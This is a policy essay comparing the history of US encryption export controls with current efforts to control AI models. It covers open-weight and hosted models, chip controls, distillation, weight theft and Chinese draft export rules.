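# Encryption as a model for controlling advanced AI: where the comparison holds and where it fails

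## The encryption precedent and the argument built on it

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which no one can break without the key using the computing power available. It pressured researchers not to publish and manufacturers to build in a way for the authorities to read messages, and it required licenses for exports. By early 2000 it had given up most of these limits. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the episode as evidence that controls on AI models will fail too. Several have done so since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to two models made by the American company Anthropic.

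Encryption and AI are both dual-use technologies, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. Governments control many other dual-use goods, such as nuclear fuel, with some success. Whether encryption is the right precedent for AI therefore depends on more specific facts about how people make, copy and use each technology.

### How encryption works

An encryption program uses a secret value, the key, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which is unintelligible to anyone who lacks the key. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces encryption from the ancient Romans to Thomas Jefferson, who as secretary of state encoded his overseas letters with a wooden wheel cipher he had invented.

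Secret-key encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so the sender and recipient must first share the key safely, for example by meeting or using a trusted courier. An army or an embassy can do this, but a shop cannot do it with a million customers it has never met.

Public-key cryptography made encryption useful to ordinary businesses and individuals because it lets two strangers communicate in secret without having met. Each person creates two linked keys: a public key, which anyone may know and which can only lock messages, and a private key, which unlocks them and which the owner keeps secret. A customer can look up a bank's public key, lock a message with it and send it over an open network, and only the bank can read it.

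Key length is the number of bits (ones and zeros) in a key. Against a well-designed secret-key cipher, an attacker has little choice but to try every key, and each added bit doubles the number of keys. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in a little over two years, and every 128-bit key in about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Public-key systems use longer keys because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure instead of trying every possibility. A longer key adds very little work for the person encrypting. Export rules came to be based on key length because officials could write it into a license and it roughly separated what an intelligence agency could break from what it could not.

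A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows its design, because only the key has to be secret. Cryptographers therefore publish their designs for others to attack, and distrust designs that outsiders have not examined. Publication also gives any competent programmer, in any country, what they need to build the cipher.

### How an AI model works

A present-day AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find these numbers by training the model. They start with nearly random weights and run the model on enormous amounts of text or other data, repeatedly measuring how far its output is from the desired output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. For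 the largest models, it is so large that a training run occupies a data center full of specialized processors.

When the finished model runs, its weights stay fixed, and the hardware performs one pass of arithmetic for each small piece of the answer. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training or even understanding it.

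Control depends heavily on what the developer does with that file. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released under a permissive license in June 2026. Users can train it further and run it on their own machines with no connection to Zhipu. R Street's *Model Panic* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to strip out the model's safety controls. Zhipu cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

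A hosted model stays on servers owned by its developer or a cloud company. Users send requests over a network and receive answers, but never the weights. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The leading American models are hosted, while the leading Chinese ones can be downloaded. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (2026) treats this as the structural difference between the two countries' industries.

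### The American dispute in outline

- Until the mid-1970s: Government agencies held what Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, calls "a monopoly in practice if not in law". Hardly anyone else used advanced cryptography.
- 1976: Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. The National Bureau of Standards announced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a public design, for less sensitive government messages and for companies.
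- Late 1970s to 1982: The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to restrain academic research. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA settled for voluntary review, and by 1982 researchers had submitted twenty-five papers.
- 1980s to 1996: The State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. Americans could still make and use any encryption they liked at home, as *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal study of the period, points out.
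- 1993 to 1997: The White House proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government would hold, and then looser forms of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key for the authorities. Engineers, companies and civil-liberties groups defeated these plans.
- The 1990s: Litigants, among them the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, challenged the export rules in court on free-speech grounds.
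- 1996: The National Research Council concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. In November President Clinton signed an order that, as Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, recounts, moved responsibility for encryption exports to the Commerce Department.
- September 1999 to January 2000: The White House announced an end to nearly all restrictions on retail encryption products, whatever their key length. The Commerce Department issued the new rules on 14 January 2000, and the computer industry, according to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, regarded them as a victory.

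Some licensing requirements remained. *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service briefing last updated in 2001, describes a system in which the Commerce Department required licenses for certain items and allowed others to be exported under license exceptions.

### The argument from encryption

Those who cite this history against AI controls stress different parts of it. Assembled from their writings, the argument runs as follows.

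1. The item that the government wants to control is information.
2. A copy of it costs almost nothing to make or send, and no customs officer sees it cross a border.
3. People abroad can make the item themselves, or one as good.
4. A licensing rule therefore burdens those who obey the law, chiefly domestic companies and their customers, while the people whom the government fears get the item elsewhere.
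5. So control fails.

The comparison predates the current debate. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of how criminals and states might misuse AI, listed four ways in which AI resembles cryptography: both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. From these it inferred that governments might by default turn to the controls they had once applied to cryptography. This was partly a warning, since the survey also cited export controls on cryptographic algorithms as a case of poor regulation to learn from. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), a paper on making AI models harder to adapt to harmful ends, reported a similar view from the researcher Carrick Flynn, who used software piracy as the comparison instead of encryption. Flynn thought that people would evade export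 controls on general-purpose models through the channels software pirates already use, and that such controls would hurt innovation. He recommended controls on AI hardware instead.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the most explicit recent version of this argument, holding that open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Inspectors can find and count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but anyone can instantly copy a weights file or an encryption program. The paper takes the failure of the 1990s export rules as evidence that restricting distribution will not work for weights either.

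Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, argues that strong encryption was already available abroad, so the controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers. He sees the same doctrine in the June 2026 order, which counted access by a foreign employee in California as an export, just as the old rules had counted showing cryptographic source code to a foreigner. Lawyers call the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country a deemed export. *The Crypto Wars Are Back, This Time over AI Models*, a post by the software company Corgea, treats the 1990s as an experiment that the country has already run. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* (2026) draws on the Clipper chip to defend open models, and a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, places calls for AI restrictions in a line of recurring alarms that includes strong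 encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021. The last three sources don't study the encryption record but appeal to a story their readers already know.

R Street, a free-market think tank, reaches much the same conclusion while hardly mentioning encryption. Its commentary on the June order argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage in making or using a technology that few parties control and others cannot easily avoid. Officials who enforce ordinary export controls track serial numbers, assess storage sites and visit buyers to confirm that the goods are where they should be. R Street objects that a model reached through a cloud service has no inventory to count and no site to visit, and that users can disguise their location with commercial software. *Model Panic* adds that denying people one provider's model may only change where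 they get the capability.

The conclusion that "control fails" needs qualifying, because a policy can fail to keep a technology from determined users and still slow its wider adoption. There is good evidence that the rules did not keep strong encryption from determined adversaries. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that motivated users, probably the people who most worried the security agencies, could still acquire it. But he also judges that the controls very likely limited how far strong encryption spread around the world, and Kehl and colleagues describe delay as one of the government's reasons for keeping them.

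An article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, says the Clinton administration loosened encryption controls in the late 1990s because it judged that secure communications and a strong American technology industry were worth some loss of intelligence. On this account, the government changed course at least as much because its priorities had changed as because the controls couldn't be enforced. A government weighing the same trade-off for AI could decide differently if the harms were larger.

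Foreign supply also works differently in the two cases. Once a cipher's key is long enough, nobody can break it, and a stronger cipher adds little for the ordinary user. A sound foreign encryption product was therefore a full substitute for an American one. With AI, improvements have so far continued to matter, because a better model can do things that a worse one cannot. The National Law Review cites evaluations by the US government's AI testers, who in July 2026 judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. That short lag makes no difference for many purposes, but foreign developers have shown only that they can supply something close to the best American models. This is a weaker premise than the one the encryption companies could rely on.

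Several writers accept much of the argument without concluding that governments should leave AI alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes shifting governance to the hardware, which can be inspected. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, grants that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A writer in Lawfare, an American journal of law and national security, doubts that chips are one of them. The July 2026 article called the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening. That does not settle whether the controls worked, since Chinese developers might have come closer still with unrestricted access to chips.

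### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer's report for the research organization RAND is the most systematic attempt to determine which precedent fits AI. He compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a statement hosted by Mozilla had called for openness. Vermeer rates each technology on whether it poses security or safety risks, is dual-use, has high barriers to competing in its development, and involves physical assets that someone can control.

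| Vermeer's criterion | Encryption | Nuclear | Genetic engineering | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pose risks to security or safety? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it dual-use? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it hard to enter the field as a developer? | No | Yes | No | Less so over time |
| Are there physical assets that someone can control? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ratings are coarse, and Vermeer does not present the criteria as a complete list. Genetic engineering gets a "no" for dual use because he is rating the biotechnology policies of about 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for DNA experiments. The Internet's "no" for risk also reflects its early years. Encryption and nuclear technology score the same on the first two criteria and opposite on the other two. The state considered both dangerous, and both had civilian uses. But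 nuclear weapons required great resources and materials that inspectors could track, while encryption required only a computer and some mathematics.

The table has no column for AI because Vermeer thinks that AI covers too many different things for one rating and that its future characteristics are uncertain, so he sets out scenarios instead. If AI proves to be very risky, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored, parts of the nuclear model may suit it. If it poses little risk, light governance like that of the early Internet may be enough. In the scenario closest to encryption, AI poses substantial risks but almost anyone can develop it. Vermeer cautions governments against moving aggressively in that case and suggests that they look to genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted institutions agreed on norms of conduct.

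He uses the encryption record to warn about any rule that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He finds that export controls did not in the end stop the spread of cryptographic algorithms or the software that implemented them, and that American free-speech law made the legal basis for such controls doubtful. His second warning, which he considers more important, is that governments should avoid policies that set national security against economic strength. He also notes that the security risks from the spread of encryption were probably smaller than those people now consider for AI, which makes the precedent a weaker guide to how much control is worth attempting.

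Vermeer attaches an important condition to the third scenario. He writes that controlling the relevant physical assets may not be possible if developers can eventually make dangerous models easily on general-purpose computing hardware. A desktop computer of the 1990s could run strong encryption, and no government could have restricted desktop computers. The nuclear column of his table is the better guide on this point if dangerous AI models continue to require large numbers of specialized chips, but the encryption column is better if ordinary computers become sufficient. The 2018 survey listed general-purpose hardware as a plain similarity between AI and cryptography. By October 2022, the United States was restricting exports of specialized AI chips to China, a policy that makes sense only if that similarity no longer holds, at least for the largest models.

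Vermeer's condition concerns making a model, which is harder than running one. A developer may need a data center of controlled chips to train a model, but if it then publishes the weights, people with far less hardware can use and adapt the model. AI can thus resemble nuclear technology before the weights are published and encryption afterwards. *Self-Destructing Models* objected in the year the chip controls began that they may no longer suffice against people who adapt a model someone else has already trained.

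### Four targets of control

Rules for controlling AI can target at least four things: research knowledge, published weights, hosted models and chips. The history of encryption controls bears on each differently.

| Target | What a rule would restrict | Nearest counterpart in encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Research knowledge | Papers, lectures and technical advice on how to build and train models | Academic papers on cryptography |
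| Published weights | Posting a model's weights for anyone to download | Encryption programs and source code posted online |
| Hosted models | Use of a model over a network, or transfer of the file behind the service | None |
| Chips | Sale of the specialized processors that train and run large models | None that served as a chokepoint |

The comparison is close for research knowledge, since in both fields academics and companies develop methods that rivals can learn from papers. But knowledge, which was most of what an encryption product required, is a smaller part of what a leading AI model requires. Foley writes that foreign companies built their own versions of DES because its design was public and the government could not restrict ideas. Someone who reads a paper on training methods still has to find the data, chips and money for a training run.

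Published model weights closely resemble the encryption programs that circulated on the Internet in the 1990s, such as Phil Zimmermann's email program PGP, more than any other part of AI does. Both are files that are easy to copy, and their authors cannot recall the copies. The resemblance is weaker before publication. A few people with modest means could write an encryption program, so suppressing one program left many others able to write another. Few organizations can pay for the large training run needed to produce a leading model's weights. A government can therefore approach these organizations before they publish, provided it has authority over them.

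A hosted model has no real counterpart in encryption. Companies sold encryption as a device or program that customers ran themselves, so that they would not have to send their plaintext to a distant server and trust whoever ran it. Key escrow came closest, because a third party kept a copy of the key, but the user had the encryption device and could go on using it. The provider of a hosted model keeps the model itself. The premise that copies cost nothing does not apply here in its usual form, because the customer never receives a model to copy. R Street is right that there is no warehouse for an inspector to visit, but the company can turn the service off, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026.

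A rule on hosted models can restrict two separate acts, sending the weights abroad and letting foreigners use the model remotely. American regulators restricted the first before the second. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of how export law reached AI, describes a January 2025 rule that was the first to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The US government later rescinded the rule but kept the underlying legal powers. The June 2026 order also covered remote access, both from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States, according to the former State Department official Chris McGuire in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

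Encryption has no useful counterpart to AI chips. Manufacturers did build special encryption hardware, and the export rules covered it, but people who could not buy it could run encryption software on an ordinary computer. Vermeer therefore gives encryption a "no" for controllable physical assets, even though all encryption runs on some machine. Large AI models, by contrast, depend for now on processors that a government can specify in a rule.

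A measure against one of these targets may not affect the others. In April 2026, Anthropic limited a powerful model, Claude Mythos, to a small group of organizations. R Street reports that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle then obtained comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. The restriction held for the hosted model but did not affect the model files that other developers had already published.

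## Can publication be stopped?

Between 1975 and 1982, the NSA tried to gain some control over what cryptographers outside the government published. It sought a say in their research grants, used secrecy orders against inventors who applied for patents, and asked to see papers before publication. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the effort "a dramatic failure". Some researchers cooperated, but the agency did not prevent the publication of work on public-key cryptography.

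Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, sets out the agency's reasons. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, or learn from a paper that their existing ones were weak. Published work might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which stayed in service for decades. Some encoding equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War.

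### How public-key cryptography got out

Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper described the general idea of a public key and a practical way for two strangers to agree on a secret over an open line. They openly choose a prime number *p* and a smaller number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder left on dividing *g<sup>a</sup>* by *p*. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder for *g<sup>b</sup>*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Because (*g<sup>a</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup> equals (*g<sup>b</sup>*)<sup>*a*</sup>, both get the same number, which they can use as a key.

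With *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, for example, secrets of 6 and 15 give messages of 8 and 19 and a shared value of 2. An eavesdropper can work out secrets this small by trial and error. When the prime has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the secrets on an ordinary computer.

The NSA had regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, though it acknowledged that they had developed it without seeing classified material. By 1978, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published RSA, a full public-key cipher. The NSA objected when they mailed copies of the paper around the world, but MIT's lawyers successfully contested the objection, according to *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021).

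In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn it that speakers on cryptography at a symposium it was planning at Cornell University might break the arms-export rules. Those rules covered unclassified technical data about encryption devices as well as the devices themselves, so a talk to an international audience could count as an export. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency was behind the letter and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

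The symposium went ahead in October and the government took no action, but the warning still had some effect. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for his defense, so his faculty adviser presented the paper instead.

That same October, the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order under a 1951 law. Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no justification, no end date and no means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the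 government withdrew the Davida order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October.

The NSA also had a quieter influence over research, through grants. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund cryptographic research, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic science, found no basis for the claim. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals if it gave reasons for any objection. In the summer of 1980, Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest, saying that publishing the results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding. The NSF funded the work instead, but required Adleman to submit any potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT objected to those terms for Rivest and negotiated others. MIT already sent its cryptography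 papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

### The voluntary review of papers

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members were mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

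In 1981 they proposed a voluntary system instead. The NSA would define the subjects it cared about and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the committee's advice.

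Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about actual systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported at the time that an NSF advisory committee also opposed the plan.

Accounts differ on how well the review worked. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982. The NSA found security problems in only two, and it settled both with the authors. Pierce, writing two years later, repeated a judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. He added that the NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws because so few people cooperated. Fischer and colleagues, by contrast, report that the NSA made few requests, usually for minor changes, and sometimes helped researchers avoid secrecy orders. The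 review probably worked as a courtesy among people already willing to consult the agency and had little effect on anyone else.

In 1989, the NSA failed to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox on much faster encryption methods. Xerox agreed to the NSA's request to withhold it, but a reviewer who objected leaked a copy, and the computer scientist John Gilmore distributed it. The NSA then withdrew its request.

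Wallerstein had pointed out that the conditions for the review were unusual. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency understood the subject, and few papers caused it difficulty. The NSA itself expected that as the field grew, a major breakthrough would be more likely to slip through. A review without penalties could not last once the field included researchers who had no ties to the NSA and could reach readers without a journal.

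### Rediscovery and the spread of PGP

British government scientists discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that it was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a version of what became RSA in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange described above. GCHQ disclosed none of this until December 1997, but academics reached the same results on their own, so its lead over the public lasted only two to six years.

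Other secrets lasted longer. By 1974, IBM's designers of DES knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by comparing how pairs of similar messages encrypt. They kept it secret at the NSA's request, and no one published the technique until about 1990. Rediscovery therefore limits how long secrets last, but its timing is unpredictable, and the known cases exclude any secrets that outsiders have not yet found.

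Finished programs were even harder to hold back than papers. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. He hurried because a Senate bill called on makers of communications equipment to give the government access to messages. Other people posted the program on the Internet, and users abroad soon had it. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann for unlicensed export in 1993 and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, though a conviction would not have removed any of the copies.

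In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable instructions for the program, as a book in a typeface that scanners could read. The government had been much less willing to restrict printed books than disks, and the courts later took up the free-speech questions this distinction raised. When a new version of PGP came out in 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code, corrected the errors and compiled a working program, although nobody had sent the code out of the United States in electronic form.

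### GPT-2 and LLaMA

AI developers made two early attempts to limit the release of a model, and neither lasted long. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published a paper on the method and released a small version with about a twelfth as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Over the following months, it released larger versions while watching for misuse.

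In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size replica of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was like a cipher in that it was small enough for two capable outsiders to rebuild from a published description.

Meta's LLaMA, by contrast, spread through a leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, a restriction that depended on every recipient keeping the files private. Within about a week, someone had posted a download link that anyone could use. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating. No one had to repeat Meta's training run, which used far more computing power than the Brown students had paid for.

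The idea of staged release persists. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This can delay publication but cannot undo it if testers later find a danger they missed.

### Why the leading laboratories keep quiet

By 2023 the leading laboratories had stopped publishing much of what they knew, though no government had ordered them to. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March of that year, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as its reasons.

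A developer that has paid for a large training run usually earns the money back by charging for access. If it publishes the weights, any cloud company can sell the same model without having paid to train it. A detailed account of the methods would also spare rivals the cost of failed experiments.

A company that is behind has different incentives. Chinese developers publish weights to win trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* adds a national motive: China cannot match American hardware, so it releases models for developers everywhere to improve, which partly offsets the effect of the chip controls.

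The NSA was trying to restrain academics whose careers depended on publishing. A government that wanted less frontier AI research published would find the leading companies already inclined to agree, but would have much more trouble with the companies trailing them and with universities. Fischer and colleagues considered a voluntary review of AI papers, modeled on the one for cryptography, and expected few researchers to take part unless the risks became far more immediate and severe. They thought such a review would be practical only for narrow subfields, because the field is very large and its researchers work across borders and compete to publish quickly. They also saw little use for secrecy orders, because these apply only to patent applications and AI researchers usually post their results online first.

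### A method is not a model

Even publishing AI methods in full would give away less than publishing cryptographic methods did, because readers would still have to train the model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a team that can keep a huge training run working. Some of the engineering skill this requires is learned through practice and hard to write down.

Published weights don't fill this gap completely. They reveal a model's structure, but ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers usually keep back the training data, the method for preparing it, and the training code. A recipient can therefore use such a model without being able to build its successor.

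Developers also differ in computing power. According to Epoch AI estimates reported by ChinaTalk, the Chinese models with the most training compute had used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations as of October 2026, a fifth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the 2025 American rule on model weights. Access to published methods cannot explain that difference, because Chinese developers read the same papers as everyone else. Falling training costs, discussed in the next section, may weaken this barrier.

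### How far open models trail

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough measure of how long a capability stays exclusive. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, put it at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models.

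Epoch's figure measures how long open-weight models take to match the general capability of closed models. The institute looked only at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so its figure is more useful to a government worried about hacking but less informative about everything else. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* gives the gap as about 15 percent in performance, which does not convert into months.

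Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. That has not happened so far. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* described open-weight models as rapidly closing the gap.

A lead of a few months is much shorter than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography, which ended for good once the academics had published. But a closed AI developer can stay a few months ahead indefinitely by building a better model while others catch up with its earlier one. The measured lag also depends on what followers choose to release. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, it would grow even if their own models were as good as before.

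### Distillation and theft

Distillation is one reason closed models stay ahead by so little, though how much it contributes is disputed. In distillation, a developer collects one model's outputs and uses them to help train another. The new model learns to imitate the answers without its developer seeing the original model's weights. In an early demonstration in March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. For less than $600, they produced a model that followed instructions much better than the original LLaMA.

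Cryptographers design a cipher so that an attacker who collects any amount of its output still learns nothing useful about the key. An AI model's output, however, necessarily shows some of what the model has learned, and that output is the product customers pay for. A provider can forbid copying in its terms, watch for suspicious volumes of requests and close accounts, but a rival can still learn something from any useful answers the provider sells. Training another model on those answers, known as distillation, also has limits. The copier needs a capable model to begin with, and a model that imitates the answers may not gain the ability behind them.

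Distillation is common enough that companies disagree about when it is wrong. Critics claimed that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rested on stolen material. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies rejected that charge in a joint letter in July 2026. They wanted the law to target unlawful copying and leave distillation in general alone, since every major laboratory uses it.

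Someone who steals the weights gets the original model instead of an imitation. An outsider might break into the developer's network, or an employee might copy the file. The encryption company RSA Data Security also lost a trade secret in 1994, when someone anonymously posted the design of its RC4 cipher. The leak did not expose customers' messages, because their security depended on keys that were not leaked. A stolen weights file, however, contains all of the model's capabilities.

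The size of the weights file offers a little protection against theft. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and needs about four and a half hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which gives an alert security team some chance to notice. The thief also needs enough hardware to run the model, and a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear. Keeping a hosted model's weights secret therefore depends mainly on the company's security, and a rule restricting publication adds nothing if a thief can reach the file.

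### Are developers publishing fewer weights?

In October 2026 there were signs that a government might restrict the publication of model weights, but no clear evidence that developers were publishing fewer. The strongest sign came from China, the main source of powerful open-weight models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on its models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as a ban on public release.

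On 16 October the ministry published draft rules that, according to ChinaTalk, would require a license to export the weights and core private technology of any large model that meets one of three tests: at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No Chinese model had met the first test, but four released since mid-2024 met the second. The third is vague enough to cover many more.

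In October, the CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. But the outcome could be milder. The draft exempts weights that are already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that foreigners could still use the models over a network.

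The consultation was due to run until 15 November, although exporters had to register covered technology from the day of the announcement. In the short run, the draft may increase publication, because developers have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Little would change if Beijing then granted licenses routinely, but the best open-weight models could fall further behind if it refused them.

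American policy, by contrast, had allowed publication. The January 2025 rule on model weights exempted published ones because, according to the Commerce Department, the benefits of publishing without a license "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The joint letter of July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appealed to the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the Internet. Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, said it had never sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

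Both governments exempt weights that are already public, and this is the part of the encryption record that applies most directly to AI. The comparison holds closely for published weights, which nobody can take back. It also holds for research knowledge, although readers get less from an AI paper than from a cryptography paper. It fails for hosted models, whose owners have their own reasons to keep the weights secret, and for chips, which are physical goods and can't be downloaded.

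## What does cheaper computing change?

Cheaper computing helps the user of encryption more than the attacker. Its effect on AI is less one-sided, because it lets more people train a model of a given ability but also lets the richest developers train better ones.

### Trying every key

A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right one about halfway through. If everyone's computers become twice as fast, the user can make the search take as long as before by adding one bit to the key, which requires almost no extra computing.

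DES, the American encryption standard from 1977, had a 56-bit key. In the 1990s, officials claimed that breaking a single DES message would take months on computer networks costing millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine from an ordinary PC and a large array of custom chips to prove them wrong. According to O'Reilly, which co-published a book on the machine, each chip held 24 search engines, and each engine could test 2.5 million keys a second. The chips threw out most of the wrong keys, and the PC checked the remaining keys more strictly.

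In July 1998, the machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. EFF reported a speed of more than 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus' *DES Key Search*, an account from the machine's designers, gives more than 92 billion. Both put the cost at under $250,000, most of it for research and design. The machine was somewhat lucky, since at either speed it had tried only about a quarter of the keys. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives an average search time of four and a half days. In another contest in January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together tried 245 billion keys a second and found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

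The table shows how long it would take to try every key at 90 billion keys a second and at a million times that speed.

| Key length | Number of keys | At 90 billion keys a second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 12 seconds | 12 millionths of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 9 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> years |

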